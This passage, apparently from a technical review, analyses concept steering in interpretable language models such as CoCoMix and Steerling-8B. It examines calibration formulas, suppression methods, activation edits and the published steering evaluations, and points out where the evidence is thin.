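Here W_y is the output matrix's vector for token y. (This W is unrelated to CoCoMix's matrix of the same name.)

In a toy example, a concept for publishing has the embedding (3, 4). Its length is 5, so its direction is (0.6, 0.8). The vocabulary consists of "journal" with the vector (1, 3), "website" with (1, 0.5) and "problem" with (1, −2). Their dot products with the direction are 3, 1 and −1, so the peak is 3. With τ = 6, γ is 6/3 = 2. If the last hidden state is (2.8, 0.4), the tokens start with logits of 4, 3 and 2. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) changes the hidden state to (4, 2) and the logits to 10, 5 and 0. The logit of "journal" rises by 6, as intended. If a concept's best-aligned token had a dot product of only 1.5, γ would be 6/1.5 = 4, and that token's logit would also rise by 6.

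In *Can You See What's Inside?*, an outside developer's trial of the model, Morishige (2026) used the same dot products to find out what individual concepts stand for. The highest-scoring tokens for one concept were "jokes", "humor" and "satire", and for another they were "def", "Python" and "tuples". The calibration formula uses the top token in such a list to set the strength for the whole concept. A concept that raises one token sharply would get the same maximum as one that raises a hundred related tokens equally sharply, but the second would probably affect the text much more.

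The target τ also equals the change in logit only when the direction is added once, immediately before the output matrix. Madsen and colleagues add it at every layer from L onward, and the additions accumulate in the residual stream. With four such layers, the toy hidden state would receive 8 × (0.6, 0.8), and the logit of "journal" would rise by 24 rather than 6. In a real model the rise would differ from this sum, because later layers respond to the altered state and the model rescales the result before computing its logits. The calibration still makes strengths more comparable across concepts.

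### Suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B

To suppress a concept, Madsen and colleagues both add its direction with a negative γ and lower the logits of tokens that align with the concept.

The obvious way to do the latter is to subtract a multiple s of each token's alignment, a_v = e_c · W_v, from its logit. The trouble is that many tokens have a negative alignment, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. Madsen and colleagues give an example with a concept labelled "academic and commercial publishing". Plain subtraction lowers the publishing words but promotes unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which happen to point away from the concept. They therefore pass the alignment through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

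new logit of v = old logit of v − s · ReLU(a_v)

The next table applies both versions to the toy vocabulary, with s = 2 and the unsteered hidden state.

| Token | Alignment | Unsteered logit | Logit after plain subtraction | Logit after gated subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 3 | 4 (67%) | −2 (0.2%) | −2 (1%) |
| website | 1 | 3 (24%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (27%) |
| problem | −1 | 2 (9%) | 4 (95%) | 2 (72%) |

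The gate leaves the logit of "problem" at 2, but its probability rises from 9 to 72 percent because "journal" loses probability and the total must remain 1. The rise is this large because the example has only three tokens. In a vocabulary of 100,000, most of the probability "journal" loses would go to words that already fit the context and have little to do with publishing, which is what the operator wants.

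The gate applies only to the subtraction from the logits, so the other half of the method, the negative push on the hidden state, can still promote unrelated words. With γ = −2 at the last layer, the toy hidden state becomes (1.6, −1.2) and the logits become −2, 1 and 4, the same as after plain subtraction, including the unwanted rise for "problem". Applying the gated subtraction afterwards gives −8, −1 and 4, which lowers the publishing words further but doesn't undo the rise. In the real model, the layers after the push may weaken or strengthen this effect.

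Gated subtraction also gives each token the same penalty in every context, because the penalty depends on the concept's direction and the output matrix, not on the hidden state or whether the model predicts the concept at that position. "Journal" gets the same penalty in a sentence about a diary as in one about a publisher, and a passage could still discuss publishing in words that aren't aligned with the concept. The negative push, by contrast, can adapt to context because later layers process the altered hidden state together with everything else.

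### Editing a concept activation directly

As in CoCoMix, an operator could change a prediction in Steerling-8B. For each known (labelled) concept, a small network computes an activation between 0 and 1 from the last hidden state, and the model multiplies the concept's embedding by it. Unlike a CoCoMix logit, the activation has a clear zero point, so setting it to 0 removes the concept's contribution, while 1 gives the concept full weight.

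Amplifying or suppressing a concept can change the output only if the model does not recompute the remainder, ε, after the edit. The model passes h̄ = k̂ + û + ε to the output matrix, where k̂ is the weighted sum for the known concepts, û is the sum for the unknown (unlabelled) ones, and ε = h − k̂ − û is the part of the original hidden state h that they leave out. Substituting the definition of ε gives h̄ = h whatever the activations are, so recomputing ε after changing an activation cancels the change.

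In the toy example, suppose the publishing concept has an activation of 0.2, so it contributes 0.2 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8) to the hidden state (2.8, 0.4). The other concepts together contribute (2.0, −0.6), which leaves (0.2, 0.2) for ε. If the operator raises the activation to 1, the publishing concept's contribution becomes (3, 4).

| What happens to ε | Value of ε | State passed to the output matrix | Logit of "journal" |
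|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (0.2, 0.2) | (2.8, 0.4) | 4 |
| Edit, with ε held fixed | (0.2, 0.2) | (5.2, 3.6) | 16 |
| Edit, with ε recomputed | (−2.2, −3.0) | (2.8, 0.4) | 4 |
| Edit, with ε left out | (0, 0) | (5.0, 3.4) | 15.2 |

Holding ε fixed is the simplest choice because the state then changes by exactly the change in activation times the embedding, here 0.8 × (3, 4). The operator can therefore calculate the effect on every logit in advance.

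*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design that did not have this problem. That model passed only k̂ + û to the output matrix, so any change in an activation reached the logits. The paper proposed setting unwanted concepts to zero and scaling others up or down. The released model includes the remainder, ε, and its software avoids the conflict by omitting ε whenever an operator edits a known concept. If the operator edits only unknown concepts and the remainder is switched on, the software recomputes ε, which cancels the edit.

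Leaving ε out lets the edit reach the output, but it also changes the output by itself. If the operator sets the publishing concept to 0.2, the value it already has, the state passed to the output matrix changes from (2.8, 0.4) to (2.6, 0.2), and the logit of "journal" falls from 4 to 3.2, although no concept has changed. The effect may be mild in practice, because Madsen and colleagues randomly removed parts of ε during training, which trained the model to work with less of it. A fair test of an activation edit would still compare it with an edit that sets the concept to its existing value.

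Guide Labs has used direct edits mainly to remove concepts' contributions. In February 2026, Nguyen described suppression as a "bottleneck intervention" that removes a concept's contribution, and reserved adding embeddings for amplification. Madsen and colleagues' paper, published in August 2026, instead describes suppression as the negative push combined with gated subtraction.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a more extreme version. The company replaces the activations for a harmful prompt with activations extracted for the sentence "I cannot help with that", rather than adjusting one concept. The logits depend only on h̄, so if the copied activations account for most of h̄, the model will tend to write the copied sentence whatever the prompt was. This would show that the activations control the output, but not that the model had recognised a harmful request.

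### Changing a prediction or pushing the state behind it

Multiplying a CoCoMix logit or setting a Steerling-8B activation changes a prediction but not the hidden state from which the model computed it. Adding e_c to Steerling-8B's hidden states changes those states and every prediction the model computes from them.

If an operator changes only a CoCoMix logit and the text changes to match, the later layers must have used the concept vector, because nothing else was different. The same reasoning applies to changing a Steerling-8B activation while holding ε fixed.

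Adding a concept's embedding to the hidden state can change the output without raising the concept's activation. Madsen and colleagues write that the added direction boosts the activation, which then reaches the output through the concept module, the part of the model that predicts concepts and sums their embeddings. That may well happen, but their equations don't guarantee it, because the network that detects a concept and the embedding that represents it have separate parameters. Even if the detector doesn't respond, the added vector reaches the output because h̄ = h, with any part the concepts don't pick up going into ε. At the last layer, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the toy state raises the logit of "journal" by 6 whether the activation of the publishing concept goes to 1, stays at 0.2 or falls to 0.

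Madsen and colleagues' claim that they inject "a direction the model already relies on" needs some qualification, because the model uses K_c only after its last layer, when it builds k̂. Steering also adds the direction at earlier layers, and no part of the training objective directly trains those layers to use it as a sign of the concept. They may have learned to do so anyway, since all layers write to the same residual stream and the output matrix reads from its end. Recording the concept's activation before and after steering would show how much of the effect passes through the concept predictions.

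The two kinds of edit also differ in how predictable their effects are. Changing a Steerling-8B activation shifts each token's logit by a calculable amount, but no layers remain to fit the concept to the sentence. Raising the publishing activation by 0.8 adds 12 to the logit of "journal" whether the grammar calls for a noun or a verb. The model can adjust only when it processes the chosen word in a later step. After an edit at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can fit the concept to the context, which is probably why this kind of edit suits amplification better, but its effect on the logits is no longer a simple multiplication.

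In CoCoMix, an operator can calculate only part of an edit's effect. This includes the exact edited concept vector and the resulting change to the next layers' input. But in the 386M model the vector then passes through eighteen more layers, where attention determines how much each position draws from it, so the operator has to generate text to see how the edit changes the output.

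## What CoCoMix's steering demonstrations show

The published evidence for steering in CoCoMix is eight short text samples. Tack and colleagues multiplied the logit of one concept in their 386M model (the captions say 350M) by a constant and let the model continue a prompt. They then raised the activation of the same-numbered feature in GPT-2's SAE and let GPT-2 continue the same prompt.

The researchers used two prompts. They paired "The best platform for buying tickets is the" with concepts for website addresses, years and months, dollar amounts, and phones. They paired "Latent concept modeling is a" with the concepts for years and months, phones, politics/law, and aggressive tone. Each of the eight pairings has one sample from each model.

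### The eight samples

Without steering, CoCoMix continued the ticket prompt with "vernacular ticketing system" and an official's remark about fixed ticket prices. GPT-2 wrote only "iphone app". For the other prompt, CoCoMix described a technique for modelling complex systems, and GPT-2 described a part of the design process. The table shows the steered results.

| Prompt | Amplified concept | CoCoMix's text | GPT-2's text | Concept present in CoCoMix's text? |
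|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Site address (23843) | Recommends "Ticketmaster.com" | Gives a ".com" address for an online ticket store | Yes |
| Tickets | Year/month (15687) | "by the end of the year", then broken phrases about fans | A Facebook page, and a ticket "for a month or two" | Yes, but the text breaks down |
| Tickets | Dollar (12783) | A website, and a ticket that costs 25 dollars | Four prices in three sentences | Yes |
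| Tickets | Phone (19193) | Recommends the "iphone" for buying tickets | Repetitive praise of the iPhone | Yes |
| Concept modeling | Year/month (15687) | Help for the community "by the end of the year" | Rambling text with "a month" and "two-year-old" | Yes |
| Concept modeling | Phone (19193) | Data in a "relational database" | Installing software for an Android device | No |
| Concept modeling | Politics/law (6781) | The White House and a policy it doesn't have | A law from 2010 about data | Yes |
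| Concept modeling | Aggressive tone (8984) | "thing? I'm not sure what is going on here." | "thing of the past", then "A concept?" | Doubtful |

The site-address edit worked well, producing "Ticketmaster.com", a real address that suits the sentence. The dollar edit worked too, though the unsteered text already mentioned ticket prices and the edit added only a specific amount. Under the dollar edit, the model also recommended a "website" and praised it in nearly the same words as under the site-address edit. We can therefore attribute the address to the site-address concept, but not the word "website".

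Three of the five CoCoMix texts on this prompt, including the unsteered one, open with the odd word "vernacular", so the runs may have shared a random seed. That would reduce chance differences between the texts but not eliminate them, because even a meaningless disturbance can change one word and so alter the text after it.

On the ticket prompt, the phone edit made CoCoMix write about the iPhone, though with a grammatical error ("is the iphone is a great way"). The same prompt and edit are uninformative for GPT-2 because its unsteered text was already about an iPhone app.

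The phone edit failed on the second prompt. CoCoMix's passage is about data in a relational database and doesn't mention a phone. Tack and colleagues still count it among the outputs "aligned with these concepts", and they appear to have highlighted the word "database" as the match. Phones and databases both belong to computing, but by that standard the unsteered sentence about modelling complex systems would nearly count too.

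The phone logit may have been too low for a multiplier of 10 to bring the concept past TopK, since phones are a less natural topic after a sentence about concept modelling than after one about buying tickets. GPT-2's edit may not have had this limit, and GPT-2 did write about Android. Alternatively, the concept may have entered the vector, but the later layers did not use it. Recording the phone logit and the concepts TopK keeps at each token would distinguish the two explanations.

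The year/month edit produced "by the end of the year" on both prompts. On the second, the sentence is fluent but no longer about concept modelling. On the ticket prompt, the text becomes incoherent and repeats "by" four times in two sentences. Neither text names a month. In the new model, this concept may represent deadlines more than dates in general, and an edit applied at every token would keep making "by" more likely after the date is complete. Two samples are too few to establish this.

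Steering toward the politics/law concept clearly works, although CoCoMix's text is about politics and GPT-2's is about a law. CoCoMix's text also leaves the prompt's subject, while GPT-2's stays with computing and data.

The aggressive-tone sample is hard to judge. "I'm not sure what is going on here" reads more naturally as bewilderment, though a reader who knows the label may hear impatience in it. Both models' texts begin with "thing" and contain a short question, so concept 8984 may well have a similar effect in both, but its label may be wrong.

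On this reading, six of the eight CoCoMix samples contain the target concept, and five of those six are readable. Four of the six come from the ticket prompt, which was the easier test because a sentence about buying tickets is already likely to continue with a web address, a price, a date or a phone.

### What the comparison with GPT-2 supports

Tack and colleagues included GPT-2 to check whether a concept keeps its meaning in the CoCoMix model. Most of the pairs suggest that it roughly does. This was not guaranteed, because only the training labels link the two models' concepts. Amplifying concept 23843, for example, produces a web address in both models, which would be very unlikely if the concept numbers had lost their meaning in training.

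The evidence would be stronger with a blind test, in which a judge tried to match each steered text to a concept without seeing its label. The site-address, dollar and politics samples would probably pass, but the database passage would not.

The samples also add to the evidence from the ablations, because the researchers edited a logit inside a finished model and the text usually moved in the expected direction. The later layers must therefore respond to the concept vector, at least when one of its concepts is much stronger than usual. The samples don't show how much those layers depend on it at ordinary strengths.

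The comparison doesn't show that CoCoMix is easier to steer than an ordinary model. GPT-2 had no special training for steering, yet the target concept appears in seven of its eight texts, or six if we don't count the iPhone that also appeared without steering. We can't rank the two models from these counts, because GPT-2 is a third of the size, the edits differ, and the steering strengths are unknown. A fairer test would steer the ordinary 386M model, which Tack and colleagues had already trained for other experiments, through its own SAE.

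### How much eight samples can establish

The researchers don't state how many texts they generated, which multiplier produced each one, or how they chose the six concepts out of 32,768. They write only that they "identified" concepts during their analysis. If that analysis included trial edits, the six may be the ones that happened to work.

Trying more multipliers makes a chance success more likely. If a concept turns up by chance in one text out of twenty, someone who tries twenty multipliers and prints the best text will have an apparent success 64 percent of the time, even when the edit does nothing. And if the eight samples were drawn at random, without selection, six successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 35 and 97 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval).

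Amplifying randomly chosen concepts would have shown how often the target concept appears after any disturbance. *SAE++* (2026), a paper on steering models that process images as well as text, includes this kind of control. Across ten target concepts, a language model judged that attempts to insert a concept succeeded 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.2 percent for random steering and 4.7 percent for no steering. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this wide. CoCoMix's edits might do as well against such a baseline, but nobody has published that comparison.

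Tack and colleagues also didn't measure fluency or show the same edit at several strengths. At a lower multiplier, the broken year/month text might have been readable, or it might have lost the date too. Multipliers below 5 would probably be the most informative, because the concept vector's direction may change little above 5.

None of the eight samples is presented as suppression, although the multipliers went down to −10. The effect of suppression could be weak, since a negative multiplier normally only deletes the concept. But the unsteered text for the ticket prompt mentions ticket prices, so the researchers could easily have suppressed the dollar concept and checked whether the prices disappeared. They would also have needed a control with random steering, which can remove a concept too. In *SAE++*, random steering removed the target concept in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 35.7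 percent for that paper's own method, and the concept never disappeared without steering.

### The claim of steerability

Tack and colleagues write that CoCoMix "enhances interpretability and steerability" because people can inspect and modify the predicted concepts. They call this a transparent way to guide the model's internal reasoning. Both statements also appear in the abstract of the ICLR version.

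Steering is a side topic in the CoCoMix paper, which is mainly about training efficiency, and the captions describe the steering samples as qualitative demonstrations. The samples support the modest claim that an operator can select some concepts by number in a trained CoCoMix model, amplify them, and often get readable text about them.

The word "enhances" implies a comparison with a similar model trained without concepts, but the experiment doesn't include one. The appendix also cites the second prompt as support for the method's "robustness", though that prompt retests only two of the concepts from the ticket prompt, and steering failed for one of them, phones. The samples show changes in topic and wording, but they don't test whether steering can guide the model's reasoning, because none of the prompts poses a problem whose answer an edit could change.

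### Replications and a later relative

No independent replication of these demonstrations is known, and no scored test of steering in any CoCoMix model is known either. The 2025 paper links to code, so a group able to train a 386M model could run such a test.

The closest later work with measurements uses a different design. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, to write text while conditioning on SAE features from Google's Gemma 3. They grouped 7,208 features into 844 units. A separate encoder processes the active and inactive units for each segment of about 256 tokens, and the part of the model that writes the text attends to the encoder's output but cannot alter it. When generating, the model predicts the units for the next segment and conditions on its predictions, much as CoCoMix does for each token.

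Mancelle differs from CoCoMix in two ways that relate directly to CoCoMix's weak points. CoCoMix uses a softmax loss, under which a logit of zero has no fixed meaning. Mancelle's feature loss instead treats each unit as a separate yes-or-no prediction, so a logit of zero always means a probability of 50 percent. Mancelle also has an explicit signal for "this feature is absent", so the model is trained on negative instructions.

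Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 100 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, at twelve strengths. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. On the 50 concepts they also used for adversarial tests, their figures imply an average concept score of about 1.3 before any attack, at the strength that best balanced concept and fluency.

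Castillo and colleagues also built the kind of control that CoCoMix lacks. They compared Mancelle-400M, which is close in size to the CoCoMix model in the demonstrations, with a conventional model of nearly equal size trained on the same data. They report that steering was far stronger or more fluent in Mancelle-400M than in the control. Under adversarial prompts meant to undo the steering, Mancelle-400M kept concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50, while the control reached at most 0.83.

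These results make it more plausible that training a model on SAE features can make it easier to steer, but they don't transfer to CoCoMix. During training, Mancelle receives features computed from the text it is about to predict. These features contain information that the preceding text does not, so training strongly encourages the model to rely on them. Castillo and colleagues strengthened this effect by splicing unrelated passages together, which makes the preceding text less useful for prediction. CoCoMix computes its concept vector from the token's own hidden state, so the later layers could in principle work out everything in the vector from that state. They need the vector less, and editing it may have less influence.

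The operator's edit also differs from CoCoMix's. In the main tests, Castillo and colleagues estimated a mixture of units for each target from example texts or a one-sentence description, then blended it with the model's own predictions, rather than raising a single numbered concept. Even a high score for Mancelle therefore doesn't show how often amplifying one concept, as in CoCoMix, would be enough.

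## How well Steerling-8B responds to concept injection

Unlike CoCoMix, Steerling-8B has been scored on steering. Madsen and colleagues added a target concept's direction to the model's hidden states, which they call injection, and measured how strongly the concept appeared in the text. They first tested a version of the model saved late in pretraining, the main training run of 1.2 trillion tokens. They listed the result as one of the model's weaknesses, changed the next stage of training, and repeated the test.

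### The test

The researchers drew 72 concepts at random from the 33,732 labelled ones, so the sample wasn't chosen to favour concepts that steer well. For each concept, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens under three conditions: without steering, with the concept's label and description in front of the prompt ("prompting"), and with injection. The procedure follows the AxBench benchmark, which Castillo and colleagues also used for Mancelle.

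A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, gave each continuation a concept score and a quality score, each from 0 to 2. For the concept score, it received the continuation and the concept's label and description, with instructions to go by meaning rather than exact words. A score of 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means the evidence for it is weak or indirect, and 2 means it is clearly present. For the quality score, it also received the prompt. A score of 0 means the text is incoherent, severely repetitive or unconnected to the prompt, 1 means it is understandable but has awkward phrasing, jumps or mild repetition, and 2 means it is fluent and coherent.

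The researchers combined the two averages with the harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

The harmonic mean stays low if either score is low. A concept score of 2 and a quality score of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 1.05 but a harmonic mean of only 0.19, so a method can't score well by filling the text with the right words if that ruins the sentences.

| Pretrained model | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
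|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Injection | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Injection clearly has an effect. The unsteered concept score averages 0.033, which is close to zero, as expected when the prompt is unrelated to a randomly chosen concept. Because the ratings are whole numbers, at most about 3 percent of the unsteered texts contained the target concept.

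A concept score of 1.072 is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nearly every text hinted at its concept, or that about half expressed it clearly and the rest not at all. Madsen and colleagues don't report the distribution of scores, the injection strength, the layer at which injection began or the number of continuations per concept.

Injection lowered the quality of the text by 39 percent compared with prompting, but by only 12 percent compared with the unsteered text. Madsen and colleagues call the drop substantial, which fits the comparison with prompting. The unsteered text scored 1.108 on the judge's scale, which means it was readable but already had noticeable faults. Prompting probably raised quality because the description gave the model a subject to write about, which the bare prompt did not.

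### Concepts that did not respond

The activation of roughly a third of the concepts, mostly less frequent ones, stayed near zero throughout the text at every injection strength. If the researchers counted this share among the 72 tested concepts, the share in the whole library could be from 24 to 45 percent, or about 8,000 to 15,000 concepts.

Injecting a concept more strongly doesn't necessarily raise its detector's activation, because adding the concept's embedding to the hidden state may not change the detector's output. Suppose the detector for the publishing direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier toy example computes 4x − 3y − 14 for a hidden state (x, y) and then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The state (2.8, 0.4) gives −4, which maps to an activation of 0.02. Adding γ · (0.6, 0.8) changes the result by γ · (2.4 − 2.4) = 0, so the activation stays at 0.02 for any γ. The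 logit of "journal" still rises by 3γ.

The text could therefore express a concept even when injection didn't change that concept's activation. Madsen and colleagues published only the overall average concept score, about 1.07. If the third of concepts with unchanged activations all scored zero, the rest must have averaged about 1.6. If activation made no difference to the text, both groups would have averaged about 1.07. Separate scores for the two groups would show how much the missing activation mattered to an operator.

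They attribute both the loss of quality and the unresponsive concepts to pretraining, where the model never encountered injection and so did not learn to handle it. This is a reasonable explanation for the loss of quality, but it doesn't fully explain the unresponsive concepts. The model had never encountered the injection of any concept, yet it responded to two thirds of them, so a concept's rarity must matter too.

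One way a concept's rarity could matter is through Steerling-8B's concept loss, which trains the detectors to match the labels and averages over all 33,732 labelled concepts. Almost all of them are absent from any given passage. A detector that gives a rare concept a value near zero everywhere, even in the few passages that contain it, adds very little to the average loss. Such a detector would fail on ordinary text as well as under injection.

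Running the detectors on real passages about the unresponsive concepts would test this diagnosis. If the activations rise there but not under injection, the diagnosis looks right, and if they stay near zero, the detectors are weak. Guide Labs reports that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2 percent, meaning that a passage with the concept gets a higher activation than one without it about 96 percent of the time. This doesn't rule out weak detectors, because AUC measures only the ranking. An activation of 0.002 for a passage with the concept and 0.001 for one without it would count as a success. An average over many concepts can also hide failures among the rare ones.

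The most direct test of the diagnosis would be to train two copies of the model that differ only in whether their training includes injection, and count the unresponsive concepts in each. Madsen and colleagues trained such a pair but compared only the average scores.

### Training the model to respond

The remedy was part of mid-training, a shorter stage of 150 billion tokens that started from the pretrained model. It needed more precise labels. In pretraining, a label states only that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk, a short stretch of text. The model combines its activations at the chunk's masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

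chunk probability = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With activations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.84, so one high activation is enough to make the result high. But injection happens at individual positions, and the model has to learn which positions should respond. Madsen and colleagues therefore used a separate dataset of about 400 million tokens, in which each token is tagged only with its own concepts. In a sentence about a landlord who keeps a deposit, "landlord" might be tagged with tenancy law, while "who" would not.

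During a steering phase, the researchers inject concept c at the masked positions whose hidden words carry its tag. They then add two losses to the ordinary loss for filling in masked words. The first is the respond loss:

L_respond = −(average of log k_c over the injected positions)

Here k_c is the activation of the injected concept. The loss is 3.9 when the activation is 0.02 and 0.1 when it is 0.9, so training pushes the activation towards 1 wherever the researchers inject the concept.

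The second is the express loss:

L_express = −(average of log P(T_c) over the injected positions)

P(T_c) is the total probability the model gives to a set of words typical of the concept. The researchers choose these words by their lift, which is a word's frequency in chunks with the concept divided by its frequency in the whole corpus. If "tenant" makes up one token in 500 in chunks about tenancy law and one in 50,000 overall, its lift is 100. "The" is about equally common in both, so its lift is close to 1 and it is not in the set.

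The express loss depends only on the total, so favouring "tenant" over "lease" doesn't change it. The ordinary loss determines that choice by rewarding the word that actually appeared, which helps keep the sentence grammatical.

With the respond loss alone, a concept could reach full activation while its embedding still raised the logits of filler words. The express loss alone would let the later layers learn to turn the injected vector into suitable words without raising the activation, as in the toy example. An operator who checked the activations would then see no sign of the concept behind the text. Using both losses trains the model to raise the activation and produce suitable words together, although Madsen and colleagues didn't test either loss alone.

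After 100 steps of ordinary training, the researchers interleaved four steering phases of 90 steps, each one pass through the 400 million tokens. Together the phases used about 1.6 billion tokens, or roughly 1 percent of mid-training. Both losses had levelled off by the fourth pass. The researchers placed the phases early to avoid interfering with the abilities that the rest of the run was meant to build.

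During this training, the injected concept always matches the hidden word, so the model learns to treat injection as a reliable hint about what belongs at that position. In actual steering, an operator usually injects a concept that the prompt gives no reason to expect, and the model has not been trained to reconcile the two.

The remedy may also have included few examples of rare concepts. Pretraining chunks average about 112 tokens, so 400 million tokens make about 3.6 million chunks. A concept that occurs in one chunk per million would appear in about four of them, unless the researchers selected the data to include it more often. Madsen and colleagues don't report how many of the 33,732 concepts the dataset covers. Training on common concepts could help rare ones through the layers they share, but each concept also has its own weights in the detector, and a rare concept's weights would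 be trained on few or no examples.

Very common concepts raise a different problem, because they have hardly any typical words. In FineWeb Atlas, a related concept library from Guide Labs, the label "matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58 percent of chunks. If those chunks are of ordinary length, no word can have a lift above about 1.2 for that label, so the express loss would push the model towards words that barely distinguish the tone.

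### Where the improvement came from

Madsen and colleagues measured the effect of the steering phases by training two copies of the pretrained model, one with the phases and one without. Each copy trained on 10 billion more tokens of math-heavy text. The full mid-training run included the phases but used a different mix of text, with more code. The table shows the scores under injection.

| Model | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
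|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| 10 billion more tokens, no steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| 10 billion more tokens, with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Full mid-training, with steering phases | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Ordinary training raised the concept score by 0.136, and the steering phases added only 0.036. Quality rose by 0.017 from ordinary training and by another 0.150 from the steering phases. The phases therefore seem mainly to have taught the model to keep writing well under injection, which fits the diagnosis for the loss of quality. They did much less to make the concept more present on average, although both new losses directly trained the model to do this.

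Ordinary training may have helped for several reasons. Pretraining had ended with the learning rate still at its peak, and mid-training brought it down to zero, which usually improves a model's predictions. The mid-training recipe also replaced heavy masking with an even spread of masking rates, stopped replacing the model's own concept predictions with correct labels, and dropped the remainder ε 30 percent of the time instead of 10. This last change forces the model to rely more on its concept embeddings, the vectors that steering adds. It isn't clear which of these changes the 10-billion-token runs included, so nobody outside Guide Labs can separate their effects.

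The differences are also small for a test of this size. With 72 concepts and ratings between 0 and 2, the margin of error around an average concept score is about 0.2. Comparing two models on the same concepts is more precise, but Madsen and colleagues don't give error margins for either the averages or the comparisons. A gain of 0.036 could easily be due to chance. The gain of 0.150 in quality is more convincing, but still far from certain.

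The control run's scores on five ordinary benchmarks differ slightly from those the researchers report elsewhere for the same mathematics-heavy run, and they exactly match those of a run that mixed real web text with synthetic rewrites. If the steered run used only real text, it differed from the control in its web text as well as in the steering phases. This probably matters little, because the kind of web text had almost no effect on the benchmarks, but the researchers didn't report its effect on steering.

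The steering phases did not consistently lower scores on those five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 38.4 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and fell from 43.1 to 41.5 percent on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Scores on the other three changed by less than a point.

After full mid-training, the model had almost the same concept score as after the shorter run with steering phases, but its quality score was 0.075 lower. Some of the benefit may have faded during the full run, which included about 148 billion tokens of ordinary training in addition to its steering phases. The different mixture of text or chance could also explain the lower score.

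Madsen and colleagues also report a stricter measure for the pretrained and final models, computing the harmonic mean for each text and then averaging the results. If one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, the harmonic mean of the average scores is 1, even though neither text is useful. The average of the two texts' harmonic means is 0. The score rose from 0.843 for the pretrained model to 0.963 for the final model. Since a text can score at most 2, at least 42 percent of the pretrained model's texts and at least 48 percent of the final model's must have scored above zero for both concept and quality.

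The final model's harmonic mean of 1.148 is close to the 1.156 for prompting, but the prompting figure comes from the pretrained model. Mid-training raised MMLU accuracy by about 17 points, so it may well have improved the model's response to prompts too. The researchers report neither a prompting score nor an unsteered score for the final model. Without an unsteered score, readers also can't tell whether the steering phases reduced the damage from injection or made all of the model's text more fluent.

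### The unresponsive third after the remedy

Madsen and colleagues write that after the steering phases the model activates the target concept in a single injection step at a strength of 1. This would be a large improvement on a model in which a third of concepts never activated. But they don't report how many concepts they checked, whether these included the ones that had failed, or what share still fails to activate.

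The average scores allow only a weak inference. If a third of the concepts still had a concept score of zero, the others would need to average 1.87 out of 2 to produce the final 1.247, which is possible but very high. More likely, either the share of failures shrank or many of the unresponsive concepts had been appearing in the text all along. The same reasoning applies to the run without steering phases, where a concept score of 1.208 would require the responsive concepts to average 1.81. Much of any improvement may therefore not have depended on the steering phases.

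### An earlier test with more prompts

Nguyen had published a larger test in February 2026, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, or 2,000 texts in total. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters again judged the texts on the same two scales.

| February test | Concept score | Quality score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Injection | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |

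The concept score is much lower than in the August paper, although the model appears to be the same or nearly the same. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the public release two days before Nguyen's post and gives a training total of 1.35 trillion tokens, which matches the final mid-trained model. A weaker injection would explain the pattern, since it would put less of the concept into the text and damage the text less. The difference could also come from the prompts or the choice of concepts. We can't tell which explanation is right because neither publication gives its injection strength.

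Nguyen concludes from the harmonic mean that steering involves no serious trade-off between concept and quality. The quality score stayed fairly high, at 84 percent of its unsteered value, but a concept score of 0.783 means that at least 22 percent of the steered texts, or more than 430 of the 2,000, showed no trace of the target concept. With 20 prompts per concept, Guide Labs could have reported whether these failures came from a few concepts that never work or were spread across many that sometimes do. An operator could avoid concepts that never work by testing them in advance, but would have to check every output to catch occasional failures.

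Both tests cover only labeled concepts, because the judge needs a label to look for. Madsen and colleagues write that steering also works for the roughly 100,000 unknown concepts, but report no scores for these concepts.

### Instruction tuning and suppression

All of these scores are for base models, which continue a text rather than answer a user. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to follow instructions, keeping the concept losses from mid-training but dropping the respond and express losses. They report no steering scores for this model. Injection may still work, since the steering phases in mid-training were also followed by a long stretch of ordinary training. However, the overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, rose from 1.546 to 2.863. Suppressing a known concept could become harder if unknown ones carry more of the same information.

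The instruction-tuned model runs Clarity, a chatbot that Guide Labs introduced in June 2026 with a button for amplifying and suppressing concepts. In one demonstration, amplifying "Marine Sea Life" shifted an answer about African animals towards fish. In another, suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made a description of a computer scientist gender-neutral. The announcement includes no scores or failure rates for either kind of edit.

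No suppression score exists for the base model either. The fixed-prompt test could not provide one because the concepts almost never appear without steering, so there is nothing to suppress. A suitable test would use prompts that normally bring up the concept, then measure how often suppression removes it and how text quality changes. Nguyen demonstrated suppression of a tenancy-law concept on one such prompt, about a landlord who won't return a deposit, but scored only amplification.

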